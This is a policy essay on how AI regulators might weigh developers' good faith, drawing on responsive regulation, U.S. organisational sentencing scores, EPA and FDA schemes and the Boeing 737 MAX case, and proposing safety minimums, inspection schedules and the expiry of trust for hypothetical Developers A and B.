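Notes and drafts help a reviewer find a bad judgement after officials have made it. Legislators can also limit in advance what a judgement of good faith changes, so that a mistaken or biased one does less harm. They can copy several existing designs, some decades old.

### Cooperate first, then escalate, then forgive

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to begin with persuasion, get tougher if a company takes advantage of it, and relax again once the company reforms. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspectors in nursing homes, and concluded that most executives want both to make money and to behave responsibly. Companies exploit inspectors who only ever persuade, but inspectors who treat everyone as a cheat lose the goodwill of people who would have done more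 than the law required.

The advice also makes sense if companies care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite take this argument from John Scholz, who modelled regulation as a repeated game. In Scholz's example, a firm can honestly try to cut its sulphur pollution or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible or insist on every detail.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
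| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

If they play only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. The result is 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

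Repetition can change this if the agency plays "tit for tat", staying flexible until the firm cheats and then being strict until the firm cooperates again. A firm that cheats once saves $1 million, then pays $4 million instead of $2 million in the next round while it regains the agency's trust. Cheating is worthwhile only if the firm gives the next round less than half the weight of this one, or expects the agency not to notice. Forgiveness is also necessary, because a firm that could never regain the agency's trust would have no reason to stop cheating.

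Regulators need more than one punishment, because companies can ignore a threat that is too drastic to carry out. National banks could do so when their regulator's main sanction was to close them. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* recommends an "enforcement pyramid", which rises from persuasion through warning letters, civil penalties and prosecution to the loss of a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom because companies know they could eventually lose their licence.

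The evidence for all this is thinner than its influence suggests. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how an agency had reacted to them during investigations and found little sign of tit for tat. Where it did occur, it seemed to improve behaviour slightly but not attitudes. In another study, Parker and Nielsen found that businesses that saw Australia's competition regulator as both strong and fair managed compliance better, but only a minority thought it was responsive. A laboratory experiment gave a similar result. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved participants between groups with different inspection rates and fines based on their past compliance, and found that they responded less sharply than theory predicted.

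### When one failure is too many

Scholz liked tit for tat partly because an agency facing a persistent cheat suffers the worst outcome "only once". In the sulphur example, that outcome is a year of dirtier air. If the failure is an escaped model that kills thousands of people, the agency cannot make up for it by being stricter next year. Baldwin and Black (2008) make this criticism of the pyramid in *Really Responsive Regulation*, arguing that regulators may need to go straight to its upper levels when risks are potentially catastrophic.

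High stakes also weaken the deterrent. A developer that expects one release to put it permanently ahead of its rivals may give the next round far less than half the weight it gives this one. Baldwin and Black write that competition often affects companies' behaviour much more than regulators do. An agency also can't retaliate for something it hasn't noticed, such as the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's own engineers took from May to July to understand.

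Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-maximising firm that the regulator will deal with only once. They also want regulators to be able to shut down the rare firm that no penalty can deter. The same eight or so frontier developers will deal with the regulator for years, so they meet one of the conditions, repeated contact, well. Most of their failures will also be recoverable, such as filing a late report or keeping poor logs. Tit for tat suits those failures but not containment, where the regulator should be strict from the start.

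### A fixed weight for good conduct

Responsive regulation leaves officials to decide how far to escalate and when to forgive. American sentencing rules for organisations use points for similar decisions. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a convicted organisation starts with a "culpability score" of 5. The court adds up to 5 points, depending on the organisation's size, if senior staff took part in the crime or ignored it. It adds 3 for obstructing justice and subtracts 3 if the organisation had an effective compliance programme.

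An organisation that reports itself in time, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility gets the largest reduction, 5 points. One that cooperates and accepts responsibility but did not report itself in time gets 2, and one that only accepts responsibility gets 1.

Each score corresponds to a minimum and maximum multiplier. The court applies these to a base fine, which is usually the largest of three amounts: the organisation's gain from the crime, the loss it caused at least recklessly, and a figure from a table. (The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) updates the table.)

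One row uses real figures from an agreement excerpted in Law Insider's *Culpability Score*. The company started with 5 points and got 4 more because it had at least 1,000 employees and senior people were involved. It got 2 points off for cooperating and accepting responsibility, and its base fine was $208 million. The other two rows apply the same rules to what the company might have done instead.

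| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned no credit | 9 | 1.8 to 3.6 | $374.4 million to $748.8 million |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility (the real case) | 7 | 1.4 to 2.8 | $291.2 million to $582.4 million |
| Also reported itself in time | 4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | $166.4 million to $332.8 million |

Reporting itself in time would have cut the company's fine from $374.4 million, the amount with no credit, to $166.4 million. But a company that says nothing may never pay at all. If it cared only about the expected fine, it would report itself only if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 44% ($166.4 million divided by $374.4 million). Few outsiders can read a frontier developer's logs, so the chance of discovering its misconduct may be much lower. A discount for self-reporting therefore works best together with inspections that make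 concealment risky.

The rules also count only formal findings of similar misconduct within the past ten years as a bad record, and these add at most 2 points. A single criminal case is enough, but civil or administrative findings must cover at least two separate instances, so Developer A's single fine for one concealed incident would probably add no points.

Judges keep some freedom, because the top of each range is twice the bottom and the guidelines are advisory. They also decide whether a compliance programme was effective. In the system's first thirty years, only 11 organisations, about 0.5% of those sentenced, earned credit for an effective programme. This suggests that courts don't give credit for paperwork alone, though organisations with good programmes may also rarely end up in court.

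### What happened when companies earned lighter treatment

A discount on a fine comes after the harm. Regulators have also given companies they trust lighter treatment in advance, with mixed results.

The most encouraging evidence comes from environmental law. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators then scrutinized these companies less closely. The companies still improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. Because the companies chose to disclose, the study can't show that disclosure made them better. That doesn't matter to a regulator that only wants to use disclosure to identify reliable companies.

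An earlier study by the same researchers, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that factories were more likely to keep a commitment to police themselves if inspectors were watching them and their competitors closely. Factories with a poor compliance history were less likely to keep it. These findings are some evidence for treating A's promises more cautiously than B's, and against rewarding B by ceasing to inspect it.

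In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot scheme to "pre-certify" developers of medical software. It planned to assess companies' culture of quality, then let those that did well release some products with less review or none. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers to adopt the approach. The pilot never established whether companies with a better culture, as the agency measured it, made safer software.

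Boeing's case is much worse. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the agency's behalf, and they did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one prosecutors charged.

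A congressional investigation found that in 2016 Boeing had surveyed the employees who did the FAA's work, and that 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure. The crashes show the danger of extending trust in a company to a new and critical feature that the regulator has not examined for itself. They don't prove that delegation always fails, since commercial flying had become extremely safe while the FAA relied on it.

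The FAA has since cautiously restored some of that trust. In 2019 it took back the final safety check on each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors doing them in the other weeks. If Boeing's staff start to miss faults, FAA inspectors should notice during their weeks.

In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) is sceptical of rewards in general because companies tend to treat them as a game to win. On this view, regulators should promise a cooperative developer fewer penalties, not special privileges. This distinction is hard to maintain when every developer starts under strict rules, because any relief from those rules is a privilege.

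### The odds of trusting the wrong developer

The earlier model of strict rules can be used to estimate the risk of such a privilege. In that model, the highest acceptable risk was 10, but dishonest developers could disguise 4 points, so the limit for everyone had to be 6. Now suppose the regulator raises the limit to 10 for developers that pass a test of trustworthiness and keeps it at 6 for the rest.

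Suppose also that one developer in five is adversarial, meaning it would disguise all 4 points, and that the test passes 90% of the good-faith developers. Out of 100 developers, 72 of the 80 good-faith ones would pass. If the test also passed 10% of the adversarial ones, 2 would get through, and about 3% of the developers on the looser track would be adversarial. If it passed 50%, 10 would get through, and the adversarial share would be about 12%.

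A single bad developer could cause a catastrophe, so these percentages are less tolerable than they sound. With eight developers, the chance that at least one bad one reaches the looser track is about 15% with the better test and 57% with the worse one, compared with 83% if the regulator trusted everyone. Like the earlier polygraph calculation, this one treats the developers as independent of one another. A bad developer on the looser track could release a model with a real risk of 14.

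Good developers that fail the test keep the limit of 6, so they are no worse off than under a single strict rule. The main danger is that a bad developer passes, so the test should be hard to fake. Comparing incident reports with logs might come close to the better test, while interviews with well-prepared executives might be no better than the worse one. Any test will also become less reliable as developers learn what it rewards.

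The regulator can limit the harm from a wrong judgement by making the looser track less generous. If the track's limit were 8 instead of 10, Developer B's model, with a real risk of 8, would still pass. A bad developer wrongly placed on that track could then release a model with a real risk of 12 instead of 14. Some good developers would lose part of the benefit, but there would be less harm when the test fails.

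### Rewarding access instead of character

A developer could also earn a higher limit by accepting one of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, which would make it harder for the developer to disguise its risk. Dishonest developers would probably choose to stay on the strict track. But the deepest audits aren't yet available, so this approach can't replace judgements of good faith today.

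Dean Ball proposed something similar in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. The government would license private auditors, and a developer they certified might get protection from some lawsuits or become eligible for government contracts. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which could benefit from the arrangement. Eligibility for contracts is the safer reward, because protection from lawsuits would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent harms the auditors had missed.

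In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests a register of frontier models that involves no judgement of character. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they had trained and tested each model. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a model's registration would quickly cut off its sales. This would give regulators a sanction between fining a company and closing it. However, it would do little about a dangerous model that a developer was using only internally.

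### Four limits

If officials do judge good faith, the law should set minimum safety requirements that they cannot waive for developers they trust. Every developer would have to pass containment tests, let inspectors read its logs and prove that it could halt a training job. Trust could then affect how often inspectors came or how much routine paperwork they required. Under such a rule, an FAA engineer would have had to examine MCAS, however much the agency trusted Boeing.

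Deciding what belongs in the minimum is hard because honest developers gain little from being trusted if it covers every serious danger, but a dishonest developer can exploit any omission. Legislators could start with dangers for which a single failure might be irreversible, and let the regulator add others but not exempt a particular company from any of them.

Officials should also count only recorded conduct, such as a missed deadline, a report that didn't match the logs, or a statement that a court or agency had found to be false. Political speech and good manners would not count. One reader of Hyperdimensional suggested that auditors record what a developer gave up for safety, because a company that merely meets its own lenient standards produces no such evidence. The reader conceded that companies could game this too.

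The drawback of this restriction is that an experienced inspector may notice something is wrong long before anyone can prove it. The law could let an inspector act on a suspicion by asking questions or checking more logs, but not by changing the developer's limit or its penalty. Developers would also try to keep their records clean by settling cases without admitting anything, so the regulator should refuse to settle a concealment case without an agreed statement of facts.

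Officials should have to give written reasons, and an independent reviewer should be able to check them quickly. Ball complained in June that "nobody knows what the requirements are" for the government to approve a model's release. A judge with access to secret evidence could review the reasons within, say, ten days, while any order to halt a model stayed in force. The law should also require judges to examine the facts themselves, because a quick review is of little use if the judge defers to officials.

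Companies don't object to decisions that favour them, so someone else needs to challenge lenient ones. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups a formal role in regulation for this reason. In *Responsive regulation*, on his website, John Braithwaite warns that without third parties, money will capture and corrupt the process. Sharing details of frontier models with many groups would be risky, but one outside body with security clearances could review every decision to relax an inspection.

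Finally, judgements of good faith should expire. Trust might last a year, or end sooner if the developer changed its chief executive or built a much more capable model. If officials did not renew it, the developer would return to the ordinary rules, so favourable treatment could not continue through neglect. With only eight developers, annual renewal would not be much work. Distrust might last five years, or longer if the developer concealed something again. The safety minimum would still apply afterwards, including to a company that had behaved well only to get through the five years.

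### Developers A and B under these limits

How the law now treats A depends first on when A concealed its incident. If A did so six years ago and has hidden nothing since, the law treats it the same as B. Suppose instead that A concealed the incident three years ago.

Both companies would have to meet the same safety minimum, and A's record would not decide whether it could operate. A might also have to let an independent officer write its incident reports. The law could set a deadline for deciding on A's application, so that a hostile official could not keep inspecting it forever. If the official missed the deadline, the reviewer would decide.

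A's past would have the most effect on how often it is inspected. Inspectors might compare A's reports with its logs four times a year and B's twice, with one unannounced visit to each. B's clean record is not strong enough evidence to justify fewer than two inspections a year. If A's reports matched its logs through the end of its five-year period, its inspections would drop to two a year.

An ambiguous duty should mean the same thing for both companies, whatever their histories. The regulator should publish its reading of the duty and apply it to everyone from then on.

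An AI law could set penalties using the multipliers from the sentencing guidelines but add points for a single proven concealment. Suppose both companies break the same rule, with a base fine of $1 million. B starts at 5 points, and A starts at 7 because of its earlier concealment. If neither earns any credit, B's fine is between $1 million and $2 million, and A's is between $1.4 million and $2.8 million. But if A promptly reports itself and cooperates while B waits for someone to find out, A's score falls to 2 and its fine drops to between $400,000 and $800,000. A's current conduct would affect its fine more than its concealment three years ago, which gives it a reason to reform.

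In an emergency, neither company's word should be enough to get a halt order lifted. If A and B both said they had contained an escaped model, an inspector would have to confirm it from the logs before either could restart. If only one team of inspectors was available, officials could send it to A first and give their reasons in writing afterwards. B would then have to wait, even though officials had more reason to believe B.
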